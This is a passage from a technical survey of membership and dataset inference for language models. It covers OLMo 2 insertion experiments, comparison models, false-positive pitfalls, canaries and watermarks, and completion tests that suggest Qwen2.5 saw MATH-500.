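The effect of membership is the inserted document's gain minus its partner's gain, averaged over all pairs. The main results come from 4,832 pairs whose inserted document appeared once. Before training, the researchers compared these documents with 8.3 tebibytes of the model's earlier training data and removed any that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it.

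One exposure to a document raised its log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token, making each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is almost certainly real, but it was too small to identify most documents. Ranking all the documents by their gain gave an AUC of 0.767, but the test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate and 0.19% at a 0.1% rate. The difference within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the effect. Training shifted the inserted documents slightly upwards as a group, and no recognisable subgroup stood out.

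### How many flags are right

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 preference pairs, of which the model trained on 1,000. At the rates in this experiment, the test flags 3.8% of the members, which is 38 pairs, and 1% of the 9,000 non-members, which is 90 pairs. Only 38 of the 128 flags are right, or about 30%, and the test misses the other 962 members. In general, if p is the share of members among the pairs tested,

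share of flags that are right = TPR · p / [ TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) ]

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The answer depends heavily on p, which the auditor normally doesn't know.

| Members among 10,000 pairs | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 | About 100 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 19 | 95 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 90 | 30% |
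| 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 79% |

The high figure in the last row is due more to the base rate than to the test, because picking pairs at random would already be right half the time.

Banaei and colleagues raised the share of members caught from 3.8% to 8.8% by dividing each document's score by an estimate of its token-level noise. In the example with 1,000 members, about half of the flags would then be right. They also improved detection by setting a separate threshold for each type of document. ArXiv papers tended to score high whether or not the model had trained on them, so a common threshold was too strict for everything else. With separate thresholds, the original score caught 52% of StackExchange posts, but still only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

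The StackExchange result is encouraging for preference data, which also consists largely of short questions and answers. If it carried over, 520 of the 610 flags in the example (85%) would be correct. But the result depends on an almost perfect comparison model and on known non-members of the same type. Hayes and colleagues describe setting the false-positive rate in practice as an unresolved problem, because it requires data or cooperation from the developers and data owners.

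Training on a collection is much easier to detect than training on a single document, because small effects add up across documents while much of the noise averages out. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Documents the model never saw also gained

The collection test works only if the non-members are comparable to the members. ArXiv papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.0421 nats per token in the new model, while inserting an arXiv paper into the training data added only a further 0.0232. Unseen Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and unseen StackExchange posts 0.0066. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so the most likely explanation is that training on some papers made similar papers more predictable. Small technical differences between the two runs may have contributed, but random variation is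 too small to explain these gains, because two official runs with different data orders differed by an average of only 0.0001 on documents that neither had seen.

A tester who ignored the difference between the suspect text and the comparison text would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the suspect text. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which the model had trained on, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not help, because they all differ from the posts in the same way.

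The same thing could easily happen with preference data. Fine-tuning on any large set of chat responses tends to make other chat responses more probable, including those in a preference dataset the developer never used. To test whether the developer trained on a particular dataset, an auditor would need pairs from the same source that the developer certainly did not train on. If the dataset's creators published all of it, such pairs may not exist.

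### Repetition, forgetting and later training

Inserting a document several times made it much easier to detect. The average effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.0802 for four and 0.7258 for 32. At a 1% false positive rate, the test caught 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These percentages are rough because each level above one copy had only about 100 pairs, and one or two high-scoring non-members set the threshold.

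This matters for post-training, where developers may train on the same data more than once. The official recipe for OLMo 2 1B makes two passes over its supervised fine-tuning data but only one over its preference pairs. A chosen response that appears in both sets could therefore leave a stronger trace than one that appears only in the preference pairs, although the experiment did not test this.

The model also lost much of what it had learned from individual documents. Papers and posts inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates had a large initial effect, but at most 21% of it remained by the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, up to 82% of a much smaller initial effect remained, because the learning rate falls to zero over the stage and later updates change the model less. The differences in initial effect and retention nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents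 were about equally detectable in the finished model, though they might not be with a different learning-rate schedule.

Later training weakened the evidence of mid-training data but did not remove it. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official supervised fine-tuning, DPO on 371,767 preference pairs, and reinforcement learning. At the checkpoint corresponding to the released chat model, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the documents that stood out were often different from before. An auditor can thus look for traces of mid-training data in a finished chat model. The experiment did not measure how well the test detects the preference pairs used in DPO.

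### Comparison models an auditor can obtain

Auditors of real models don't have an exact counterfactual, so Banaei and colleagues repeated their test with weaker comparison models. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a model was trained on a collection.

| Comparison model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Same, with a threshold for each type of document | Matched pairs needed |
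|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official run with the same data order | 0.767 | 3.8% | 16.5% | 13 |
| Official run with a different data order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.2% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 87 |
| None (loss only) | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

A retrained model with a different data order was nearly as good as the counterfactual. But an auditor needs the developer's data and training recipe to make one. Anyone who has the data can search it directly, so retraining is most useful where a search fails, as it often does with paraphrases.

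For most open-weight models, the best available comparison model is an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Many developers publish both a chat model and the base model they made it from, and comparing the two can reveal data added between them. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the earlier checkpoint was a weak comparison model. At its detection rate of 1.3%, the example with 1,000 members would produce 13 correct flags and 90 false ones. About 13% of the flags would be correct, only slightly better than the 10% from picking pairs at random.

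Studies of fine-tuning on small datasets report much better results from comparing with the base model. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models fine-tuned on eleven datasets. On three of them, the plain ratio had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78. The paper's method slides short windows along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model has the lower loss, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the result. It had an average AUC of 0.839 and caught 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

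In the experiment that Chen and colleagues describe in most detail, the model made three passes over only 10,000 texts, and the non-members, which it did not train on, came from the same dataset. These conditions favour the tester. Even so, fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 nats per token on members and 0.331 on non-members, so about 84% of the improvement on members had nothing to do with membership.

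Auditors can also make a comparison model by fine-tuning the base model on similar public data, or on text that the model under test has written. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tried both on models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. Both improved some of the tests, but the original base model generally worked better and needed no further training.

The main risk with a base model is that it has already seen the data. Shi and colleagues list FLAN, a large collection of instructions and answers, among OLMo 2's mid-training data, so that "base" model has already trained on instruction data. If a preference dataset borrowed prompts or responses from such a collection, the test could fail to detect them, because it detects only what the later model learned after the two versions diverged.

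A smaller model from the same family is a common substitute. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses LLaMA 7B as the comparison model for the 13B, 30B and 65B versions. A smaller model is convenient, but it has probably seen the same texts, because models in a family often share most of their pre-training data. It is a better choice when the developer fine-tuned only the larger model on the data in question. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), comparing a fine-tuned Qwen model with a small model from an earlier Qwen generation, instead of with its exact base model, lowered the AUC only from 0.884 to 0.872.

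Comparison models from other developers are less reliable. In the same study, using one with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, reduced the AUC to 0.525. The method compares the two models token by token, which is not meaningful if they split the text differently. Comparing the probability of the whole response avoids that problem, but the two models still differ in what they have learned. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), a comparison model with a different architecture lowered the AUC by 0.106 from 0.895, while one with the same architecture that had been fine-tuned on unrelated text lowered it by only 0.031.

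This comparison is harder still with pre-training data. Duan and colleagues tried eight comparison models on Pythia 12B, which trained on the Pile. On Wikipedia passages, the AUCs ranged from 0.510 to 0.579. The best comparison model, StableLM, had itself trained partly on the Pile, which shows how hard it is to find one that has not seen the data when developers all collect the same web pages. On posts from the forum Hacker News, using SILO as the comparison model gave an AUC of 0.453, worse than guessing. SILO had trained on Hacker News data, so it may have predicted the members as well as Pythia did.

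If an auditor chooses a comparison model released before the preference dataset existed, that model cannot have trained on the finished pairs or their labels, though it may have trained on older prompts and responses that the dataset reused. But a newer model will usually assign higher probability to modern chat responses than the older one does, whether or not it trained on them, so the auditor still needs comparable pairs that the newer model has not seen.

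## Testing a whole dataset instead of one item

An auditor usually cares more about whether a model trained on a dataset, such as UltraFeedback (a public collection of responses that GPT-4 rated), than about whether it trained on any single pair. Training on a dataset is easier to detect because small effects add up over many items, as in the OLMo 2 experiment.

### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose the auditor matches each of n published pairs with a comparable pair that the model cannot have trained on, and takes the difference between their membership scores. If the model trained on the published pairs, the differences have mean δ. If it did not, their mean is zero. They have standard deviation σ in both cases, so the average of n differences has standard deviation σ/√n. The test statistic is

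z = average difference / (σ/√n)

Without training, z centres on 0. With training, it centres on √n · d, where d = δ/σ is the standardised effect. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm reports training when z is above 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting real training, the centre has to lie another 0.842 above that threshold. Therefore √n · d = 2.487, and

n = (2.487 / d)² ≈ 6.2 / d²

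An effect half as large needs four times as many pairs. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the effect size d was 0.0221/0.0309, or 0.72. The formula then gives 12 pairs, close to the 13 that Banaei and colleagues report.

If the auditor has two separate groups instead of matched pairs, both groups add noise, and each needs about 12.4/d² items. When the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the auditor can calculate d from the single-item AUC using AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The table uses these formulas, with an 80% chance of detection throughout.

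| AUC on single items | Standardised effect d | Items per group, 5% false alarms | Items per group, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 9,800 | 24,600 |
| 0.53 | 0.106 | 1,100 | 2,700 |
| 0.558 | 0.206 | 290 | 730 |
| 0.60 | 0.358 | 96 | 240 |

The third row shows the best average result in *WildTrace*. At that level, a few hundred pairs would be enough to detect that a model has seen a dataset. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 50 requires only 2.5 times as many pairs.

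Developers often filter a preference dataset and train on what is left. If they train on a share f of it, the average effect falls to about f · d and the number of items needed grows by a factor of 1/f². If a developer kept a quarter of the pairs, the test needs sixteen times as many items. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), which describes a test that needs only a model's outputs, treats training on less than half of a dataset as out of scope.

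Even a small mismatch between the two groups can cause false alarms. Suppose the model trained on neither group, but the published items are easier to predict by 0.05 standard deviations. At the 5% threshold, the false alarm rate is then about 10% with 100 items per group, 30% with 1,000 and 80% with 5,000.

### LLM Dataset Inference

The best-known test of this kind comes from Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*. It needs the model's loss on any text, and it works as follows:

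1. The data owner supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a validation set from the same source that the developer cannot have seen. The tester divides each into parts A and B.
2. The tester computes 52 membership scores for every item. Some use the loss alone, some compare it with the loss of another model, and others measure how much the loss rises after small edits, such as typos.
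3. On the A parts, a linear regression learns to predict 0 for suspect items and 1 for validation items, which gives each score a weight.
4. The tester applies these weights to the B parts, so that each item gets a single number, and compares the averages of the two sets with a one-sided t-test.

The t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect set. It uses fresh items because the regression could fit chance differences in the A parts. The weights are necessary because no single score works on every dataset. For example, a score based on replacing words with synonyms was useful on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on biomedical abstracts.

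Maini and colleagues tested Pythia 12B on 20 subsets of the Pile, using its training and validation data. With 1,000 items, the p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for every subset, and more than half of the subsets needed only about 100 items. The test gave no false positives when they compared two halves of the validation data, which the model had never seen. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, but they partly compensated by repeating the test on ten random divisions and combining the p-values conservatively, so that ten p-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.10.

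### From paragraphs to collections

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) examines how quickly detection improves with the amount of text. Its version of dataset inference combines ten membership scores for each paragraph, then compares all the paragraphs in a document or collection with paragraphs from known non-members. A "paragraph" is any passage that fits in the model's context window, up to 2,048 tokens. The average document in the Pile has about 14,000 tokens. The table shows the AUCs for Pythia 6.9B.

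| Text tested | arXiv | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

Adding up scores helps only if the individual scores contain some signal. On GitHub code, where the paragraph AUC was 0.494, the collection AUC was only 0.497 with 500 documents. Across all the experiments, a paragraph AUC of 0.51 led to collection AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65, and a paragraph AUC of 0.53 led to collection AUCs between 0.6 and 0.9.

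The collection figures are less reliable than they look. The arXiv subset had only 4,800 non-member documents, so Puerto and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping collections from the same pool. Any chance difference between the member and non-member pools would affect all of them. The Hacker News result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

Fine-tuning data was much easier to detect, which is encouraging for detecting preference data. For a Phi-2 model fine-tuned on question-answering datasets, the AUC was 0.793 for single questions and 0.993 for collections of only 20. The test still detected a collection when 20% of its questions were non-members, but when 50% were, it succeeded only half the time. For Pythia 2.8B, trained for four passes over a set of Wikipedia articles, the AUC reached 0.997 for collections of 500. A single pass of DPO would probably leave a weaker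 trace.

### Documented false positives

The Pile comes with a random split between training and held-out data, which few other datasets have. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) tried to create such a split in the simplest setting they could find. They collected posts by a single blogger on related topics, shuffled them, and divided them into a training set, a non-member set and a held-out set. Then they fine-tuned a Pythia model for one pass over the training set and ran dataset inference on the non-member set, using the held-out posts for comparison.

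The test wrongly reported that the model had trained on the non-member posts, with a p-value of 0.002 at five passages per post and below 0.001 at ten or more. A classifier that read only the text could barely tell the two sets apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. Zhao and colleagues attributed the failure to topic differences between posts. The t-test treats every passage as an independent item, but passages from one post share a subject and vocabulary, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of posts. Preference datasets that contain several pairs for each prompt have the same structure. An auditor should keep all the responses to a prompt on one side of the split and average their scores before testing.

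Using a benchmark's published test split as the held-out set can also produce false positives. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran dataset inference on three sizes of OLMo 2. It correctly detected the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, at all three sizes, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither. This is probably because the training and test splits of these benchmarks differ in difficulty or in how they were compiled.

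The study's closest case to preference data is PLLuM, a family of Polish models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then preference-based alignment. The test flagged the alignment training data for all five base checkpoints, which had not yet gone through alignment. It also often missed fine-tuning data that the later models had trained on. Those sets had only about 1,150 to 1,600 examples. Across the study's three methods, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

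Zhao and colleagues propose one of the other two methods, which creates a substitute for missing held-out data. They train a small generator on part of the suspect texts, then have it write new endings for the rest. The real endings form the suspect set and the generated ones the comparison set. Because generated text differs from real text anyway, they train two classifiers to separate the sets, one on the text alone and one on the text plus the membership scores. They count the result as evidence of training only if the classifier with the scores performs better.

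The method needs a lot of text. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave it 2,000 texts per set, the text-only classifier already reached AUCs of about 0.8 to 0.9, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were right. With generators trained on nearly the full Pile subsets, 23 were right. The remaining method, CoDeC, needs no held-out data. It checks whether an item becomes less predictable when it follows another item from the same dataset, as can happen when the model has already been trained on that dataset. But it gave nearly the same score to data the model had trained on and to held-out data from the same source.

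### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that choosing better comparison texts can't fully solve the problem behind these errors. Directly measuring the false-positive rate for a particular text or dataset would require training the model many times without that data and counting how often the test flags it, which an outsider can't do.

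Running the test on other unseen texts does not measure its false-positive rate on the text in question. In one example, half of all models trained without a certain text have a low loss on it by luck, while every other unseen text always has a high loss. A test that flags low loss has a false-positive rate of 50% on that text, but an auditor who checked it on the others would estimate 0%.

The way out is to randomise the data before publication. Suppose an author chooses one version x at random from a set 𝒳 of possible versions and publishes it. Later, an auditor ranks all the versions by the model's loss and reports training only if x is among the k lowest. If the model does not depend on the author's choice, x is equally likely to have any rank, so

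false-positive rate ≤ k / |𝒳|

where |𝒳| is the number of versions. This holds for any fixed model, however it was trained, so the auditor does not need to know anything about the training data.

Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues suggest as held-out data, do not meet this condition. A final version is usually more polished than its drafts, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedia articles about Harry.

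Preference data has the same problem when later datasets borrow prompts and responses from earlier ones. A model trained only on the later datasets may give the original pairs unusually high probabilities. In a copyright dispute, that could cause the developer to be falsely accused. The mistake matters less to someone choosing a judge, because the judge was still trained on some of the material, though perhaps without the labels.

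Puerto and colleagues disagree with the objection and suggest that their results on fine-tuned models could serve as strong evidence in court. Their high AUCs show that the signal is large, but they measured them using known members and non-members from the same source, which an outsider usually lacks. More careful statistics do not remove this requirement. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, limit the expected share of wrong accusations against image classifiers, but their method still assumes additional data from the same distribution.

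### The order of the rows

Some datasets already contain a random choice that an auditor can use. If the creators shuffled the rows before release, all orders were equally likely, and a model that never saw the file has no reason to assign a higher probability to the published one. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a test. They join the examples into one long text, measure its likelihood in the published order, and repeat this for m random shuffles. The p-value is

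p = (1 + number of shuffles more likely than the published order) / (m + 1)

If the published order has a higher log-likelihood than all 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. A much lower p-value would take an impractical number of shuffles, so a second version of the test cuts the file into blocks, such as 50 blocks of 20 for a file of 1,000 examples. For each block, the tester subtracts the average log-likelihood of the shuffled orders from the log-likelihood of the published order. A t-test checks whether the average of the 50 differences is above zero.

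To measure how sensitive the block test is, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten small test sets. The block test detected every test set that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰, but none of the three that appeared once. In a second experiment, detection became reasonably reliable at about four copies.

The test assumes that the dataset was published in random order. It gave significant results on 14 of MMLU's 57 files for models that could not have trained on them, including GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. Those files were probably not in random order. Oren and colleagues therefore ask dataset creators to shuffle their data and say that they did. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several 7-billion-parameter models and multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model except the base version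 of Gemma. One benchmark, XQuAD, keeps questions about the same passage together, so its order is not random and some of these results may be false positives.

For preference data, the row-order test mostly detects whether the model was pre-trained on the dataset file. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) point out in *STAMP Your Content* that the test relies on the model having processed many rows together in one context window. DPO normally treats each pair as a separate example and shuffles the pairs, so the model cannot learn their published order. A negative result therefore does not rule out that a reference model was trained on that dataset with DPO.

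Swapping the chosen and rejected labels does not give a similar test that works after DPO. An auditor could check whether the model agrees with the published labels more than with randomly swapped ones, but a good judge will often agree with the published labels without having seen the pairs, because someone chose the winning responses for being better. A judge that agrees with 700 of 1,000 labels is more than twelve standard deviations above chance, so the test would flag every competent judge, including those that had never seen the data.

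### What a publisher can build in

A publisher of preference data can create the missing randomness before release, most simply by withholding part of the dataset. The publisher flips a coin for each prompt, or draws prompts at random, and keeps the selected prompts and all their responses private. The auditor later compares the model's scores on published and withheld prompts, then randomly reassigns the "published" and "withheld" labels thousands of times to see how often a difference that large arises by chance. This avoids the error in the blog experiment because it treats each prompt as a single unit, as the original random selection did.

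By the earlier calculation, an AUC of 0.53 on single items requires about 1,100 withheld prompts, and roughly twice as many if the auditor also has to learn weights for the scores. The publisher has to leave those prompts out of the public dataset and keep them secret. Testing a model through its developer's servers reveals the prompts to the developer, so each audit should use a different portion of them. If the prompts came from a public source, the model may have seen the withheld ones too, which would make training on the dataset harder to detect. Random withholding also doesn't show whether the model trained on the dataset itself or on copies in other datasets.

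Random strings, known as canaries, are less affected by copying because nobody has a reason to quote them. A publisher might add a random nine-digit identifier to some of the responses and keep a record of it. A test that flags the model only if it assigns the real identifier a higher probability than all 999 random alternatives has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. However, a developer can filter out such strings, and a model trained on them learns to produce meaningless text. One string seen once may also leave no detectable trace, so the publisher needs many.

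Some datasets already contain suitable strings. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use cryptographic hashes, shortened links and similar strings that occur in code and forum posts. They generate 127 new strings of the same type for each real one and test whether the real ones rank unusually high. With 100 real strings per dataset and a threshold of 0.01, the test identified every training subset they tried on three Pythia models and OLMo 7B. It gave no false positives in seven comparisons with unseen data. The generated strings must match the real format exactly, because even a difference in letter case led to false positives.

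Few preference pairs contain hashes, but many contain numbers. Rossi and colleagues replaced the numbers in GSM8K problems with other consistent values, and detected fine-tuning on 100 problems with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This variant is less reliable because people chose the original numbers. If they favour round or convenient numbers, a model may assign the originals a higher probability without having seen them.

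A publisher who doesn't want to add strange strings can randomise the wording instead. Rastogi and colleagues have a language model rephrase each text several times, each time with a different watermark. The watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and makes words from one list slightly more likely. The publisher releases one version and keeps the others private. If the perplexity of the model being tested, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, is consistently lower on the released versions than on the private ones, the model has probably trained on the released versions. Comparing versions of the same text removes most of the variation between items, which makes the standardised effect larger.

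They tested this by continuing to train Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included four rephrased benchmarks. Each item appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. The test detected all four, with p-values between 7 × 10⁻⁶ and 7 × 10⁻⁴, while ordinary dataset inference, which used unseen questions for comparison, detected only two. Without watermarks, the paired test still detected all four, but with p-values of up to 0.02. The test raised no false alarms on a model that had not seen the benchmarks, or on unseen questions watermarked with the same keys as the released ones. *RepoMark* (2025) applies the same principle to code. The author publishes one of several equivalent versions of each file, chosen at random, and the test has a guaranteed limit on false detections.

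Rephrasing preference data takes extra work because it may change which response is better. The publisher would have to rephrase both responses and check the labels again. Rephrasing also gives every response some of the rephrasing model's style, which could bias a judge from the same model family.

None of these methods shows whether a model has seen the labels. To test that, a publisher could apply the same rule to the labels by adding pairs of equally good responses and choosing each winner with a coin flip. A model that had not seen these labels would agree with half of them on average. If training raised the agreement to 60%, about 150 such pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase at a 5% false-positive rate. The dataset would then contain 150 meaningless labels, very few among tens of thousands of pairs, but the publisher would have to keep secret which ones they were.

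## Asking the model to reproduce the data

Most of the tests described so far need the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. Many commercial judges return only text, so an outsider has to look in the model's output for evidence that it was trained on the data. The simplest test is to give the model the first part of an item and see whether it writes the rest.

The strictest score is exact match, the share of items whose missing part the model reproduces word for word. ROUGE-L also gives credit for partial copies. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose a tester cuts off the end of the scattering answer, "so blue reaches the eye from every direction", and the model writes "so blue light reaches the eye from all directions". The two endings have eight and nine words and share six of them in order ("so blue reaches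 the eye from"). In a common version of the score,

ROUGE-L = 2 · 6 / (8 + 9) ≈ 0.71

The exact match score is zero and the ROUGE-L score is 0.71. The ROUGE-L score alone doesn't show that the model has seen the text, because most people explaining the colour of the sky would write something similar. It has to be compared with a control, such as the same model's score on items it cannot have seen, or another model's score on the same items.

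### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used both controls on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. They cut mathematics questions after 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had each model continue them, without any chat formatting, by choosing the most probable token at each step. One question in MATH-500, a popular benchmark, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and goes on to ask whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

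The table shows the results of prompting the models with the first 60% of each question. Each cell gives the exact match rate, followed by ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark (number of problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6% / 78.1 | 21.2% / 61.0 | 3.8% / 40.6 |
| AMC (83) | 42.2% / 70.3 | 33.7% / 64.4 | 0% / 30.6 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% / 55.3 | 13.3% / 48.7 | 0% / 30.8 |
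| AIME 2025 (30) | 0% / 34.9 | 0% / 37.6 | 0% / 33.5 |
| MinervaMath (272) | 0.4% / 31.2 | 0.4% / 32.4 | 0% / 29.5 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0% / 32.8 | 0% / 32.7 | 0% / 31.9 |

Qwen completed none of the new LiveMathBench questions, which suggests that its other completions don't come from skill at guessing how mathematics questions end. The MATH-500 endings don't seem easy to guess either, since Llama did poorly on them. The two AIME rows are the closest comparison because they come from the same exam a year apart. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of 30 questions from 2024 and none from 2025. The ROUGE-L scores of around 30 for the new questions show how much overlap to expect without memorization.

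The results depend on how much of the question is hidden. With 80% of the question visible, even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, and all three models completed some AIME 2025 questions, so some short endings must be guessable. With only 40% visible, Llama completed 0.6% of MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2%.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model's continuation contained the correct answer to the original question. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. A model can hardly solve a problem it has only partly read, so Qwen had probably seen the MATH-500 solutions as well as the questions.

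### Why random rewards seemed to work

Shao and colleagues had reported earlier in 2025 that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Wu and colleagues reproduced the result on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved both when a coin flip decided each reward and when the reward went to answers matching a common wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or got worse.

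Much of the apparent gain came from formatting. The base version of Qwen does badly on questions in a chat template it never trained on, and the training mostly restored the accuracy it had without the template. To test whether memorization explained the rest, Wu and colleagues generated a set of new arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation. On problems with five and ten steps, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen. Random rewards and rewards for a common wrong answer produced small, unstable gains at best, and these faded on the longer problems. Rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined the model's performance.

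They trace the effect to the training algorithm, GRPO, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, here to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit takes effect and random updates raise the token's probability on balance. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates rarely reach either. Memorized answers consist mostly of high-probability tokens, so random rewards make the model more likely to produce them.

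The same argument applies to any high-probability token, memorized or not, and later work suggests that contamination is only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that random rewards improved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models can't have memorized. One checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although its training questions were strings of random tokens with a mathematics instruction around them. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, so the typical effect is smaller. In support of the contamination account, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training with incorrect rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at completing truncated problems but had no significant effect on Llama or OLMo.

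The completion rates are strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500, whichever explanation of the rewards is right. When a reward model is being tested, a policy's score on familiar prompts can rise even if the rewards carry no information about quality.

### Naming the dataset

A chat model may answer a truncated question instead of continuing it. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) therefore use a "guided instruction", which names the dataset and the split (training, validation or test) and asks the model to finish the item exactly as it appears there. As a control, they ask for a completion without naming the dataset. They test ten items per split and compare two rules for flagging a split as contaminated. The first flags it if the completions overlap with the original text significantly more on average under the guided instruction than under the control, measured by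 ROUGE-L or a similar score. The second flags it if GPT-4 judges at least one completion to be an exact copy or at least two to be near-exact copies.

The copy rule matched the human reviewers' verdicts on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. The ROUGE-L rule matched them on 13 for GPT-4 and 7 for GPT-3.5. However, the reviewers applied the same copy rule to the model's completions, so these matches don't show that the verdicts about training were right. A better check was to train GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that the reviewers had judged absent from its training data, after which it produced at least one exact copy from each.

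The general instruction is not a sufficient control. In one item from WNLI, a dataset about ambiguous pronouns, a dog chases a cat up a tree and the text ends "It waited at the top." The prompt also gives the label, which indicates that the missing sentence follows from this text. With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", an exact match. With the general instruction, it wrote a longer sentence. But a model that had seen a description of WNLI and none of its data could also produce the exact sentence by replacing the pronoun. A better control would use the guided instruction on new items written in the dataset's format.

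### Picking out the original

Recognising a text is easier than reciting it. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) shows the model an original item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and a fifth option, "none of the provided options".

Models favour certain answer positions, so the tester first runs the quiz with four reworded versions and no original. On 100 items from AG News, a set of news articles, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. The tester then puts the originals in the positions the model rarely chose. With the originals at B, GPT-4 chose B 88 times. The highest rate among these positions is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for chance:

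κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items for which the model picks the original, and p_e is how often it picks that position when no original is there. If p_o is 87% and p_e is 8%, κ is 85.9%.

Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets, then tested 100 of those items. Guided completion found at most one of the 100, while the quiz found between 70 and 87. On unseen items from the same datasets, the models picked the original only 2% to 5% of the time. This control matters because GPT-4 wrote all the reworded options, so a model might choose the original just for its different style.

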